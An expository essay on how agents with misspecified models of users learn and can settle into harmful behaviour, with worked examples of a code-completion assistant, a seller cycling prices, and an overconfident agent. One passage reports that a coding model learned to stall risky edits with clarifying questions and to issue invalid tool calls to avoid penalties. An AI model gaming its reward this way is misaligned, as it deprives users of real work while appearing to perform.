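# Whether agents that learn from users through a wrong model can settle into harmful behaviour

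## Learning about users through a model that leaves something out

Misspecified learning is learning from data while considering only hypotheses that are all wrong in some respect. Statisticians took up the problem in the 1960s, and economists later extended it to agents that act on what they learn. The problem applies to any software that adapts to people, such as a pricing system or a recommender. Such a system relies on a model of how its users behave, and the model leaves things out. Customers react to prices in ways the system does not track, and viewers click on things they later regret. The system also acts on its model, which affects the data it receives next. Can such an agent settle into behaviour that harms the people it learns from, and continue it however much data arrives?

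Code completion is an everyday example. In the code editor Cursor, a model called Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on these acceptances and rejections. In the paper's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so a suggestion is worth showing only when the user has a better than 25% chance of accepting it. Each training step needs responses to the newest version of the model, so Cursor releases that version to users and collects their responses, which takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

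The assistant improved by that measure, but an acceptance is weak evidence of what a programmer wanted. People press Tab when a suggestion is right, and also when it is close enough to fix. An assistant that counts both as approval ignores the difference between them.

### Model classes and the best wrong answer

A model class is the set of hypotheses about users or the environment that an agent can consider. For a completion tool, it might be a list of possible acceptance rates. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and as responses come in, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which those responses were more likely. The model is misspecified when the class does not contain the process that generates the data. More data cannot fix this, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already in the class.

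The outcome depends on whether the agent's class of models can reproduce the data, not on whether the agent understands its world. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes a government that thinks unemployment responds to inflation, when it actually responds only to inflation that the public did not expect. Yet for any given public forecast, some setting of the two parameters in the government's model matches the data exactly, and in equilibrium the government chooses the same policy as it would with the correct model.

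To find out which of several wrong hypotheses an agent will end up with, one needs a measure of how wrong each of them is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the true probability q(y) of each outcome y with the probability p(y) that a hypothesis gives it:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over data from the true process, of the log of the ratio between each outcome's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Unlike ordinary distance, it can differ between guesses that are off by the same amount. If a user accepts 75% of suggestions, guesses of 60% and 90% are both off by fifteen points, but their divergences (in natural logs) are about 0.050 and 0.092. The 90% guess has the larger divergence because it gives rejections a probability of only 10%, when they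 happen 25% of the time.

The basic theorem concerns data that the agent does not influence. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, belief ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent draws from one fixed process, this set consists of the best-fitting hypotheses, those with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. After any number of observations, the log odds between two hypotheses equal the prior log odds plus one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches the difference between the two KL divergences, so unless the two fit equally well, the odds grow exponentially in favour of the better fit. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in the survey chapter *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove more generally that the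 weight on any closed set of worse hypotheses shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much worse the best of them fits.

When one hypothesis fits best, an agent with a wrong model class becomes as certain as an agent with a right one, so its certainty is not a sign that its beliefs are true. Making the class bigger doesn't help much if the truth still lies outside it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that belief gathers near the KL-minimising points there too. Non-Bayesian methods have the same problem. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic regression, converges to the same best-fitting hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo credit this 1982 result to the econometrician Halbert White.

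### A user who accepts half the time

Take a user who accepts each suggestion with probability 0.5, independently of what came before, and an assistant that, for a trial period, shows a suggestion at every opportunity whatever it believes. The responses are then coin flips, and Esponda and Pouzo work through the arithmetic of coin flips in their chapter. With a true rate r and a hypothesised rate h, the divergence is

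r · log(r/h) + (1 − r) · log((1 − r)/(1 − h)).

Suppose the designers allowed for four acceptance rates: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the true rate of 0.5 are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511. The divergence is smallest for 0.6, so the assistant eventually becomes certain that the user accepts 60% of suggestions. After a hundred suggestions, fifty of them accepted, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 have already risen by a factor of nearly 800.

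Whether the mistake does harm depends on the decision based on it. At Cursor's illustrative threshold of 25%, an assistant that estimates the acceptance rate at 0.6 shows its suggestions, as it would if it knew the true rate of 0.5. If interruptions were more annoying, the designers might raise the threshold to 55%, with a reward of 0.45 for an acceptance and a penalty of 0.55 for a rejection. The assistant would then expect to gain 0.05 on each suggestion but would lose 0.05 on average, and it would keep showing suggestions after the trial period ended.

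An assistant that considers only acceptance rates of 0.25 and 0.75 never settles on either for a user who accepts half its suggestions, because both rates fit equally badly. Each acceptance triples the odds of 0.75 against 0.25, and each rejection cuts them to a third. If the odds start even, they depend only on the number of acceptances minus the number of rejections. Five more acceptances than rejections make the odds 243 to 1 in favour of 0.75, and five fewer make them 243 to 1 in favour of 0.25. This difference is a random walk without drift, which passes every level in both directions infinitely often. The assistant therefore swings forever between near-certainty that the user likes its suggestions and near-certainty that the user does not, whatever prior it starts with. Berk's paper already had an example in which belief never approaches any limit.

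### When the agent's actions make the data

The trial period was artificial. A deployed assistant chooses what to show and gets feedback only on what it has shown. Data that depend on the agent's actions in this way are called endogenous. They create a feedback loop in which the agent's action determines the data it receives, the data change its belief, and the agent chooses its next action based on that belief.

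Let the two-rate assistant choose for itself, with a threshold of 45%. For this user suggestions are worth showing. The assistant starts at even odds, which amounts to an estimate of 0.5, and so it shows them. But once rejections outnumber acceptances by one, the odds stand at three to one for the low rate, the estimate drops to 0.375, and the assistant goes quiet. A quiet assistant gets no responses, so its belief stays where it is. And because a driftless random walk is sure to fall one below its starting point sooner or later, the silence is sure to come. (This assumes an assistant that looks only to the next suggestion. One that also valued information would hold out longer and, with this list, would still stop in the end.)

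The silence is a rest point: a pattern of action that, once reached, the agent's learning gives it no reason to leave. For agents with a wrong model class, the standard account of rest points is the Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in their 2016 paper. A pattern of action, either a single action or a mix in fixed proportions, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

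1. Every action in the pattern is optimal under that belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data this same pattern produces.

The second condition restricts belief to the hypotheses h that minimise Σ σ(a) · K(h, a), where σ(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, and K(h, a) is the KL divergence between the true consequences of a and those that h predicts. The weights σ(a) create a loop between behaviour and belief. If the agent changes what it does, a different hypothesis may fit best, and a different action again may be optimal under that hypothesis. A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition, but its second condition requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo also proved that if behaviour settles at all, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

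An older concept covers part of the same ground. In a self-confirming equilibrium, as Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined it, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play. They may be wrong about what would follow from actions nobody takes. The silent assistant fits this description. It expects the user to reject most suggestions, and it never sees a response that contradicts this because it never sees a response. (It is at a Berk–Nash equilibrium as well, since with no data every hypothesis fits equally well.)

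By contrast, the assistant that believes the acceptance rate is 0.6 and keeps showing suggestions at a loss is wrong about something it constantly observes. It expects users to turn down 40% of its suggestions, but they turn down half, and no other rate on its list fits this better. Its behaviour is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium and not a self-confirming one.

One objection is that somebody would notice a steady ten-point gap between forecast and outcome, since engineers look for such gaps. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge this limit: the agents in the work they survey do not consider that their model might be wrong. That assumption is plausible for a bias nobody has recognised, but much less plausible for a gap that shows up as a single number on a dashboard. How far the theory applies to a given system depends a lot on whether anyone, or any part of the system, checks the fit of the model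 class as a whole.

### Harm to users and three causes of it

Harm means loss to the users. This is different from a loss in the payoff or reward that the agent tries to maximise, because one loss can rise while the other falls.

In an example from Esponda and Pouzo (2016), an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises them, and then watches them perform again. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. But every model the instructor considers leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, so the instructor attributes the change to the feedback. Students who did badly and were criticised tend to do better next time, while those who did well and were praised tend to do worse. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise backfires, and starts to criticise above-average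 work. Only a reputational penalty for giving undeserved feedback limits this. As that penalty goes to zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

The instructor's comments don't affect later performances, so by the instructor's own measure the only loss is to their reputation, and that loss approaches zero. If undeserved criticism is bad for students, they are worst off when the instructor loses almost nothing, so an audit of the instructor's payoff would find very little wrong.

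A wrong model class can also be harmless. In the same paper, a worker faces a progressive income tax but believes that the marginal rate is constant. If the worker models tax as a fixed amount plus a constant share of income, and shocks to income are normally distributed, the best-fitting share equals the true expected marginal rate at the chosen effort, so the worker chooses the optimal effort. If the worker models tax as only a constant share of income, the worker mistakes the average rate for the higher marginal rate and works too much. Both models leave out the curve of the tax schedule, but only the second gets the marginal rate wrong, and the choice of effort depends on that rate.

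When a rest point harms users, the cause may be a wrong model, a wrong objective or too little exploration. Two results in the 2016 paper help to distinguish these causes. The first applies when the model class contains the truth and the best-fitting hypotheses agree about the consequences of every action, including those the agent never takes. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium, which for a single agent means that the agent does as well as it can by its own measure, so any remaining harm comes from the objective. The second applies when the class contains the truth but the data don't determine the effects of untried actions. The equilibrium is then self-confirming, and the agent may be stuck because it hasn't tried an action that would correct its beliefs. If the class doesn't contain the truth, beliefs can stay wrong even when the agent never stops experimenting.

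Cursor also trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on live user responses, in a cycle of about five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science (2026), the company reported that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and to issue invalid tool calls (requests to other software that could not work) to avoid negative rewards. This is a case of a wrong objective. It can be explained without any false belief about users, because putting off a risky edit did avoid the penalty. The company therefore changed the reward.

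A filter on suggestions may explore too little. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another completion tool, scored each suggestion with a logistic regression on eleven features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who recount this, guess that the score estimates the chance of acceptance. If they are right, and if such a filter learns from users' responses, then users never see a good kind of suggestion that it wrongly scores at 10%, so their responses can't correct the score. Showing a small random share of the hidden suggestions would supply the missing evidence but cause some annoyance.

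To test whether a wrong model causes the harm, researchers can add the truth to the class of models the agent considers, leave its objective and amount of exploration unchanged, and see whether the harm goes away. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a similar comparison for chatbots that flatter their users. The wrong model is the cause for the assistant that believes 0.6, because it stops showing suggestions at a loss once 0.5 is added to its list. More exploration would not help, since the assistant already shows every suggestion.

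The silent assistant is a harder case because it has two faults: its list of possible rates omits 0.5, and it gets no new evidence while it is silent. Forcing it to show an occasional suggestion regardless of its belief ends the permanent silence, but it still goes silent repeatedly as its belief swings between 0.25 and 0.75. If 0.5 is added to its list without the forced suggestions, a bad start can still silence it. With the three rates equally likely at the outset, a single rejection lowers the estimate to about 0.42, below the 45% threshold. The assistant needs both changes to learn that this user is worth talking to.

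## A seller who has the wrong demand curve and never settles on a price

The silent assistant stays wrong because it gets no responses. A seller who posts a price always finds out how much they sold, but with a wrong demand curve they may still never settle on a price. Nyarko (1991) gave an example of this in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo work through a version small enough to solve by hand.

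The seller can charge either 2 or 10, and its goods cost nothing to make. Sales average 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high price, with some random variation around both. Average revenue is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, so the seller should always charge 2.

The seller doesn't know these averages. It believes that average sales at a price a are α − βa, where β is the number of sales it loses for each unit it adds to the price. It considers only values of α between 33 and 40 and values of β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has α = 42 and β = 4, which are both above these ranges, so the seller has ruled out the possibility that its customers are as sensitive to price as they really are. Assuming a straight line causes no error here, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

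### Why neither price lasts

In each period the seller charges the price with the higher expected revenue under its current belief, observes its sales and updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the seller charges 2 for a long time. It sells 34 units on average, so its belief moves towards the only line in its model class with α − 2β = 34. That line has α = 40 and β = 3, because any larger β would need an α above 40. On that line, the seller would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100, which is more than the 68 it earns at a price of 2, so it raises the price.

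Now suppose the seller charges 10 for a long time. It sells 2 units on average, and many demand lines fit that, from α = 33 and β = 3.1 to α = 37 and β = 3.5. These lines predict different sales at a price of 2, but on all of them the seller would sell at least 26.8 units and earn at least 53.6. That is more than the 20 it earns at a price of 10, so it cuts the price.

Neither price alone is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the data from each price make the other look better. Any equilibrium must therefore mix the two prices.

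### One period in thirty-six

Let σ be the share of periods in which the seller charges 10. The seller assumes that sales follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 around their average, and for such a model the KL divergence comes down to half the squared gap between the true and predicted averages. (A constant that is the same for every line drops out.) The best-fitting line is the one that minimises

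½(1 − σ)(34 − (α − 2β))² + ½σ(2 − (α − 10β))².

This is ordinary least squares, with each price weighted by how often the seller charges it. When σ is small, the best-fitting α is 40, the top of its range. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero then gives

β = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ).

The slope starts at 3 and gets steeper as σ rises, because the disappointing sales at a price of 10 count for more. In an equilibrium that includes both prices, the seller must expect the same revenue from each:

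2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), which simplifies to α = 12β.

With α = 40, that means β = 10/3, and the formula for β gives σ = 1/36. The seller prefers a price of 10 when the share is below 1/36 and a price of 2 when it is above. The slope reaches its upper limit of 3.5 at σ = 1/16, and the seller still prefers 2 at every higher share, so there is no second equilibrium.

| | Sales at price 2 | Sales at price 10 | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 10 |
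|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| Seller's forecast after charging only 2 | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| Seller's forecast after charging only 10 | 26.8 to 30 | 2 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| Seller's forecast when σ = 1/36 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

### The cost to the seller and its customers

Each period at the high price costs the seller 48 in revenue. The seller charges that price in one period out of 36, so it loses an average of 4/3 per period, just under 2% of the 68 it could earn.

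The error would also be easy to miss. At the equilibrium the seller expects to earn 68 − 4/3, or about 66.7, per period, and it does earn that amount. The forecast matches exactly because setting the derivative with respect to β to zero is the same as requiring the errors in the revenue forecast to average zero. An analyst who compared total forecast revenue with total actual revenue would therefore find nothing wrong, and would have to look at each price separately to see that at a price of 10 the seller expects more than three times the sales it gets. So the earlier point that engineers would notice a steady gap between forecast and outcome holds only if they break the numbers down by price.

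The loss is small only because of the ranges chosen for α and β. If the seller instead considered values of α between 33 and 36 and values of β between 1 and 3.5, then by the same calculation it would charge the high price in one period out of six. It would lose 8 per period on average, or about 12%, and its total revenue forecast would still be exactly right.

Customers lose more than the seller does. When the price is 10, the 2 units that still sell cost their buyers 8 more each, and 32 units that people would have bought at the low price go unsold. If demand falls in a straight line between the two prices, a period at the high price costs buyers 144 in consumer surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. Averaged over all periods, their loss is 4 per period, three times the seller's.

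A correct model would prevent nearly all of this. Suppose the seller extends its ranges to include α = 42 and β = 4. If it charges 2 and thinks the slope is steeper than 3.4 on average, it keeps charging 2. That is the right price, though the seller may never learn the true slope. If it thinks the slope is flatter, it tries 10, sells about 2 units each time and revises its estimate until it goes back to 2. It can't keep returning to 10 forever, because with enough data from both prices it would learn the true line and see that 2 is clearly better. Esponda and Pouzo report that in Nyarko's paper, too, the price converges to the best monopoly price if the seller's model is correct and fails to converge if it is not.

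### If actions converge, the limit is an equilibrium

The seller's price never converges. This follows from the theorem that behaviour can settle only on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof in the 2026 chapter has three steps.

1. If the actions converge to some action, the share of time the agent spends on that action, or very close to it, goes to one. Nearly all of its data then come from there.
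2. The agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit those data. This is Berk's result, extended to endogenous data, for which a law of large numbers still holds.
3. The agent chose optimally at every date. Expected payoffs change continuously with belief, so the limiting action is optimal under the limiting belief, which gives weight only to best-fitting hypotheses.

The seller's price could settle only on 2 or 10. Neither is an equilibrium, so with probability one the seller changes its price infinitely often.

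The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, because an equilibrium may exist that the agent never reaches. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibria attract learning. Esponda and Pouzo proved a partial converse in 2016 by allowing agents to make mistakes that die out over time. With suitable mistakes, agents that consider only immediate payoffs can converge to any given equilibrium.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the set of actions to which learning can converge when agents' hypotheses form a continuum, as the seller's do. It shows that any such action must be optimal under a belief confined to a particular subset of the best-fitting hypotheses. Some Berk–Nash equilibria fail this test, so learning can't converge to them.

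### Frequencies of action and weak identification

Even if a seller never stops changing its price, the share of time it spends at each price may converge. There are two ways to connect these shares to an equilibrium.

One way is to add small random shocks to the payoffs, such as a varying cost of relabelling the shelves. The seller's choice is then partly random even for a given belief. If its choice probabilities converge, they converge to an equilibrium of the problem with shocks, which is close to a Berk–Nash equilibrium of the original problem when the shocks are small. Esponda and Pouzo used this approach in 2016. The other way is to leave the problem unchanged, so that the seller never randomises, and interpret 1/36 as the long-run share of periods in which it charged 10.

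The second approach needs a condition called weak identification. It holds for a given mix of actions if all the hypotheses that best fit the resulting data make the same predictions about the actions in the mix, even if they disagree about other actions. The seller that charges only 10 meets this condition. Many lines fit its data equally well, and they all predict sales of 2 units at that price, although they disagree about sales at a price of 2. The condition also holds if the seller charges only 2, for the same reason, and if it charges both prices, because only one line then fits the data best.

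If the frequencies converge and weak identification holds at the limit, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent may have held different beliefs when it chose different actions, but in the limit these beliefs all imply the same payoffs for the actions it uses. A single belief can therefore justify all of those actions, as the definition requires.

The two-rate assistant shows what can happen without this condition, since its two rates fit equally well but make different predictions about the suggestions it shows. Suppose it can offer short, medium or long completions, and the user accepts half of them whatever their length. Suppose short ones are best if the acceptance rate is 0.25, long ones if it is 0.75, and medium ones for estimates in between. Because the assistant swings between being nearly certain of one rate and nearly certain of the other, it almost always offers short or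 long completions. But no single belief makes both optimal, since medium ones would be better at any estimate that made short and long equally good.

For cases like this, Esponda and Pouzo use a weaker concept, the generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each action in the mix can have its own justifying belief, as long as that belief is confined to the best-fitting hypotheses. Without weak identification, a limit of frequencies is only guaranteed to be an equilibrium in this weaker sense. (The assistant's own frequencies don't converge even to that. A driftless random walk spends longer and longer stretches on one side, so the share of long completions keeps drifting.)

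### Why a patient agent may stop exploring

So far the seller has cared only about revenue in the current period. A patient seller would also value information and might accept low revenue for a week to learn something useful for later, but this doesn't necessarily protect it from the effects of its mistake.

When a patient agent's action frequencies have converged to a mix where weak identification holds, every hypothesis it still takes seriously makes the same predictions about the actions it is using. It therefore expects to see nothing from these actions that would change its mind, though other actions might still teach it something. If it stays with its current actions, they must be at least as good as the others even ignoring the value of information. The mix is therefore also a Berk–Nash equilibrium for an agent that cares only about the present. However, a patient agent may leave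 some equilibria at which an impatient agent would stay.

In the classic models of experimentation that Esponda and Pouzo contrast with their own, an agent can end up with wrong beliefs because experimenting is costly. But a seller that is sure that α = 40 and β = 10/3 sees no reason to experiment because it thinks it has nothing left to learn, and making experiments cheaper would not change that.

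Patient agents don't always stop exploring, however. The 2026 chapter cites a 2017 paper by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack in which patient agents see a continual benefit from experimenting, and their actions can fail to converge where an impatient agent's would.

### Tracking the frequencies

The theorems so far describe the limit of the frequencies if there is one. To find out whether there is one, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, followed the frequencies themselves over time. Let σₜ be the share of the first t periods in which the seller charged 10. Then

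σₜ₊₁ = σₜ + (x − σₜ) / (t + 1),

where x is 1 if the seller charges 10 in the next period and 0 if it charges 2. The difficulty is that x depends on the seller's belief, which depends on everything it has observed.

Their first theorem removes this difficulty. After enough periods, the agent's belief concentrates on hypotheses that fit almost as well as possible given the frequencies so far, whether or not those frequencies ever converge. So for large t, the current frequencies are enough to work out which actions the agent might take next, up to an error that shrinks to zero.

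The steps also get smaller as t grows, since one more period hardly changes an average over thousands. If time runs on a slower clock, on which period t lasts only 1/t, the path of the frequencies looks more and more like a smooth curve. A differential equation would give the direction of that curve at each point. Here the agent is sometimes indifferent between actions, and the curve could then go in several directions, so the authors use a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible directions instead of a single one. For the seller, the rate of change of σ is

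- 1 − σ when σ is below 1/36, because the seller charges 10;
- −σ when σ is above 1/36, because the seller charges 2;
- anything from −1/36 to 35/36 when σ is exactly 1/36, because the seller is indifferent.

σ moves towards 1/36 whether it starts above or below that value. Esponda and Pouzo use this in their chapter to show that the share of periods at the high price converges to 1/36 with probability one. Although the price never settles, the seller's average revenue does, as do the average losses to the seller and its customers.

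Convergence can take many periods. If we ignore random variation in sales, a seller that charged a price of 10 in its first 100 periods needs about 3,500 periods at 2 to bring the share of periods at 10 down to 1/36. A seller that charged 2 in its first 100 periods needs only about three periods at 10 to bring that share up to 1/36. A customer who meets the first seller early on is therefore much worse off than the long-run figures suggest.

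The smooth curve is a good approximation only over a limited stretch of time, so the proof joins many stretches together. This works if every curve gets close to the equilibrium within the same fixed time, wherever it starts, because the small errors at the joins then can't build up. The seller's curves meet this condition. This is also true for a patient seller, because a seller that is sure of a single line has nothing to learn and chooses the same price as an impatient one.

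The frequencies of an agent's actions don't always converge. In another example from Esponda and colleagues, an agent has three actions with different consequences but believes that its choice makes no difference to what happens. After a long run of the first action it prefers the second, after a long run of the second it prefers the third, and after a long run of the third it prefers the first again. The only equilibrium is to spend a third of the time on each action, but any small departure from these shares grows, and the probability of converging to them is zero. Instead, the frequencies cycle. Each cycle takes the same time on the slow clock, so in ordinary time each is longer than the last by a constant factor, and the averages never settle.

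Beliefs can't go round in a circle like this when the agent's hypotheses differ in just one number between 0 and 1 and each mix of actions has a single best-fitting value, because that value can then move only up or down. Under a few further technical conditions, the agent's belief provably converges with probability one, even when its actions don't.

### Which actions can persist

Solving a differential inclusion is hard when there are many actions. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives a way to bound long-run behaviour without working out the path of learning.

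Berk–Nash rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated elimination. The first round keeps an action only if it is optimal under some belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit the data from some mix of the available actions. Each later round applies the same test to the remaining actions, using only mixes of those actions, until no more are eliminated. The surviving actions form the largest set in which data from within the set can justify every member. Esponda and Pouzo proved that any action an agent takes infinitely often belongs to this set, whether or not the agent's behaviour converges. If only one action survives, the agent's actions converge to it with probability one.

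Suppose the seller could also charge a price of 1. Under every demand line it considers, a price of 2 brings in more revenue than a price of 1, so the first round eliminates 1. Later rounds exclude any belief that only data from a price of 1 could support. The prices 2 and 10 both survive, because data from either price can justify charging the other.

The bound is weak for this seller because it allows any pattern of the two prices, while the differential inclusion gives a single long-run share. The set also stays the same if the seller's ranges include the true line. Data collected only at a price of 2 still fit the line with α = 40 and β = 3, which would justify charging 10, even though a seller with the wider ranges eventually stops charging 10. The theorem does not rule out rationalizable actions, but they may still disappear in practice.

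The method is more useful when it eliminates many actions. It assumes nothing about the agent's starting belief except that the belief gives some weight to every region of the model class. It also covers several agents who learn while their actions affect one another. *Epistemic Traps* applies it to chatbots, where the question is whether flattery survives elimination.

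## An overconfident agent that blames its partner

The seller keeps changing its price because the data from each price make the other look better. With other wrong models, behaviour settles, and the agent's adjustments take it further from the best action. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies an agent that is certain it is more able than it really is. Because it doesn't doubt its ability, it blames disappointing results on something else and acts on that belief.

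One application is a manager who shares work with a teammate. The team produces a·u(e) + φ·v(e), where a is the manager's ability, φ is the teammate's, and e is the share of the work that the manager delegates. As e rises, u falls and v rises, so a manager should delegate less to a weaker teammate. Suppose the work is split optimally and each contributes 10 units, but the manager is sure of contributing 12. Since total output is 20, the manager concludes that the teammate contributed only 8, and takes back some work that the teammate would have done better. Output falls when the manager expected it to rise, so the manager blames the teammate again.

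Heidhues and colleagues compare this to the "set-up-to-fail syndrome" that Manzoni and Barsoux described in real workplaces. A manager responds to disappointing work with closer control and duller tasks, the employee loses motivation, and the work gets worse. The manager's measure of output doesn't include the harm to the employee. In another application, a person overestimates their own attractiveness and thinks their partner shows them too little respect. The person becomes more assertive and gets even less respect, and the relationship may end in abuse.

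### The return to effort

The mechanism is easiest to follow in the paper's model of a worker or student who doesn't know how much effort pays. If effort costs e²/2, the average payoff is

(a + e)φ − e²/2,

where a is ability, e is effort and φ is the return to both. Let true ability be 1 and the true return be 1. The agent is sure that its ability is 2 and learns about the return from its results, which vary randomly around their average. For any return φ, the best effort is e = φ. The agent should therefore choose an effort of 1, which pays 1.5.

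Suppose the agent starts with the right belief about the return and chooses an effort of 1. It expects a payoff of 2.5 but gets 1.5 on average. Output before costs is 2, and because the agent believes its ability is 2, only a return of 2/3 can explain that output at an effort of 1. The agent therefore cuts its effort to 2/3. This lowers output by more than it expects, because the true return is still 1, so it lowers its estimate of the return again. After a long time at any effort e, the best-fitting return is (1 + e)/(2 + e).

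| Effort | Payoff the agent expects | Average payoff it gets | Best-fitting return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.556 | 1.444 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.445 | 1.430 | 0.619 |
| 0.618 (limit) | 1.427 | 1.427 | 0.618 |

The rest point solves e = (1 + e)/(2 + e), which gives about 0.618. At that point, the agent puts in 38% too little effort and loses about 5% of the payoff it could get.

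The table shows repeated best reply, in which the agent holds its effort fixed until its belief settles and only then chooses again. If a Bayesian agent instead adjusts after every result, its belief moves up and down with chance, and its early results at high effort continue to affect that belief. Both processes end at 0.618.

At the rest point the agent's forecast is exactly right. Heidhues and colleagues prove that even the distribution of its forecast errors matches what it expects, so this Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. An agent that knew its true ability would learn the true return. But just adding an ability of 1 to the possibilities the agent considers might not be enough. At an effort of 0.618, an ability of 2 with a return of 0.618 and an ability of 1 with a return of 1 both predict average output of 1.618 before costs. The agent would have to vary its effort to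 find out which is right.

Overconfidence can also make the agent leave a job it should keep. Suppose another job pays 1.45. The agent turns it down at first because it expects 2.5 from its current job. But that expectation falls towards 1.427, and if the agent's initial belief is concentrated closely enough around the true return, it will almost certainly switch to the other job and stay there. A realistic agent would almost certainly keep its current job and earn 1.5.

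Since people may not hold on to a mistaken view of their ability through endless feedback, the paper also considers an agent that starts out unsure of its ability. This agent observes total output and its own contribution relative to its partner's. If it unknowingly overstates that relative contribution by 2 units, it comes to overrate its ability by 1 unit, and its belief about the rest of the world goes wrong just as before. Some evidence for this kind of bias comes from a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly, in which the shares of housework that spouses claimed typically added up to more than 100%.

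### When adapting makes matters worse

If someone had fixed the agent's effort at 1, its estimate of the return would have stopped at 0.667 and it would have kept earning 1.5. Both its belief and its payoff got worse because it could adjust its effort. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens more generally for an overconfident agent that starts at or near the best action, provided that output rises with both ability and the unknown condition φ, and that the best action rises with φ but not with ability. In the effort model the best action doesn't depend on ability, and in delegation it rises with φ and falls with ability.

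How much worse things get depends on how much a wrong action lowers results. Suppose a policymaker tries to match a policy e to a country's condition φ and gets average results of a + φ − L(e − φ), where L is the loss from a mismatch. Suppose also that L is about k times the size of the mismatch, with k below 1 and the corner at zero smoothed off, as the theory requires. The policymaker is wrong about a by one unit. The table gives the resulting error in the belief about φ and the loss per period.

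| | Belief error, k = 0.5 | Loss, k = 0.5 | Belief error, k = 0.9 | Loss, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, policy fixed at the best | 0.67 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Overconfident, free to adapt | 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Underconfident, policy fixed at the best | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Underconfident, free to adapt | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A mismatch always lowers results. The overconfident policymaker is disappointed at first and becomes too pessimistic about φ. The resulting wrong policy lowers results further, which seems to confirm the pessimism. An underconfident policymaker is pleasantly surprised at first and becomes too optimistic, but the lower results from the wrong policy then reduce that optimism. The loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the original error, while the loss from underconfidence is always smaller than the error, because a loss equal to the error would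 cancel the whole pleasant surprise.

The table also shows an odd result, which the paper proves for overconfident agents in general. The more damage a wrong action does, the further the agent ends up from the right one, because it needs a more pessimistic view of the world to explain the damage.

The reassuring result about underconfidence holds for this kind of loss but not in the effort model. An underconfident agent, sure that its ability is 0.5, settles on an effort of about 1.28 and loses 0.039, while an overconfident one, sure that its ability is 1.5, settles on about 0.78 and loses 0.024. Adapting reduces the underconfident agent's error, since a fixed effort of 1 would have led it to a return of 1.33, but its error is still larger than the overconfident agent's.

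Wrong beliefs about ability can also be harmless. Suppose an agent and its teammate produce (a + φ)e − e²/2, where a is the agent's ability, φ is the teammate's and e is the agent's effort. Only their total ability matters for the choice of effort. If each has an ability of 1 but the agent thinks its own is 1.5, it will wrongly conclude that its teammate's is 0.5. The total is still right, and so is the agent's effort of 2. Heidhues and colleagues show that long-run behaviour is optimal for every error about ability only if the problem is equivalent, in the long run, to one where ability and the unknown condition matter through a single combined quantity. Statisticians usually consider it an obstacle when data can't separate two unknowns, but here it protects the agent because the two errors cancel.

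In the cases in between, the best action rises with ability. An overconfident agent then starts by doing too much, and its growing pessimism at first corrects this. The agent overshoots and ends up doing too little if the best action depends much less on ability than on φ.

Laboratory evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, letting biased people experiment and gather new information didn't correct their mistake and sometimes made things worse.

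### Why belief converges

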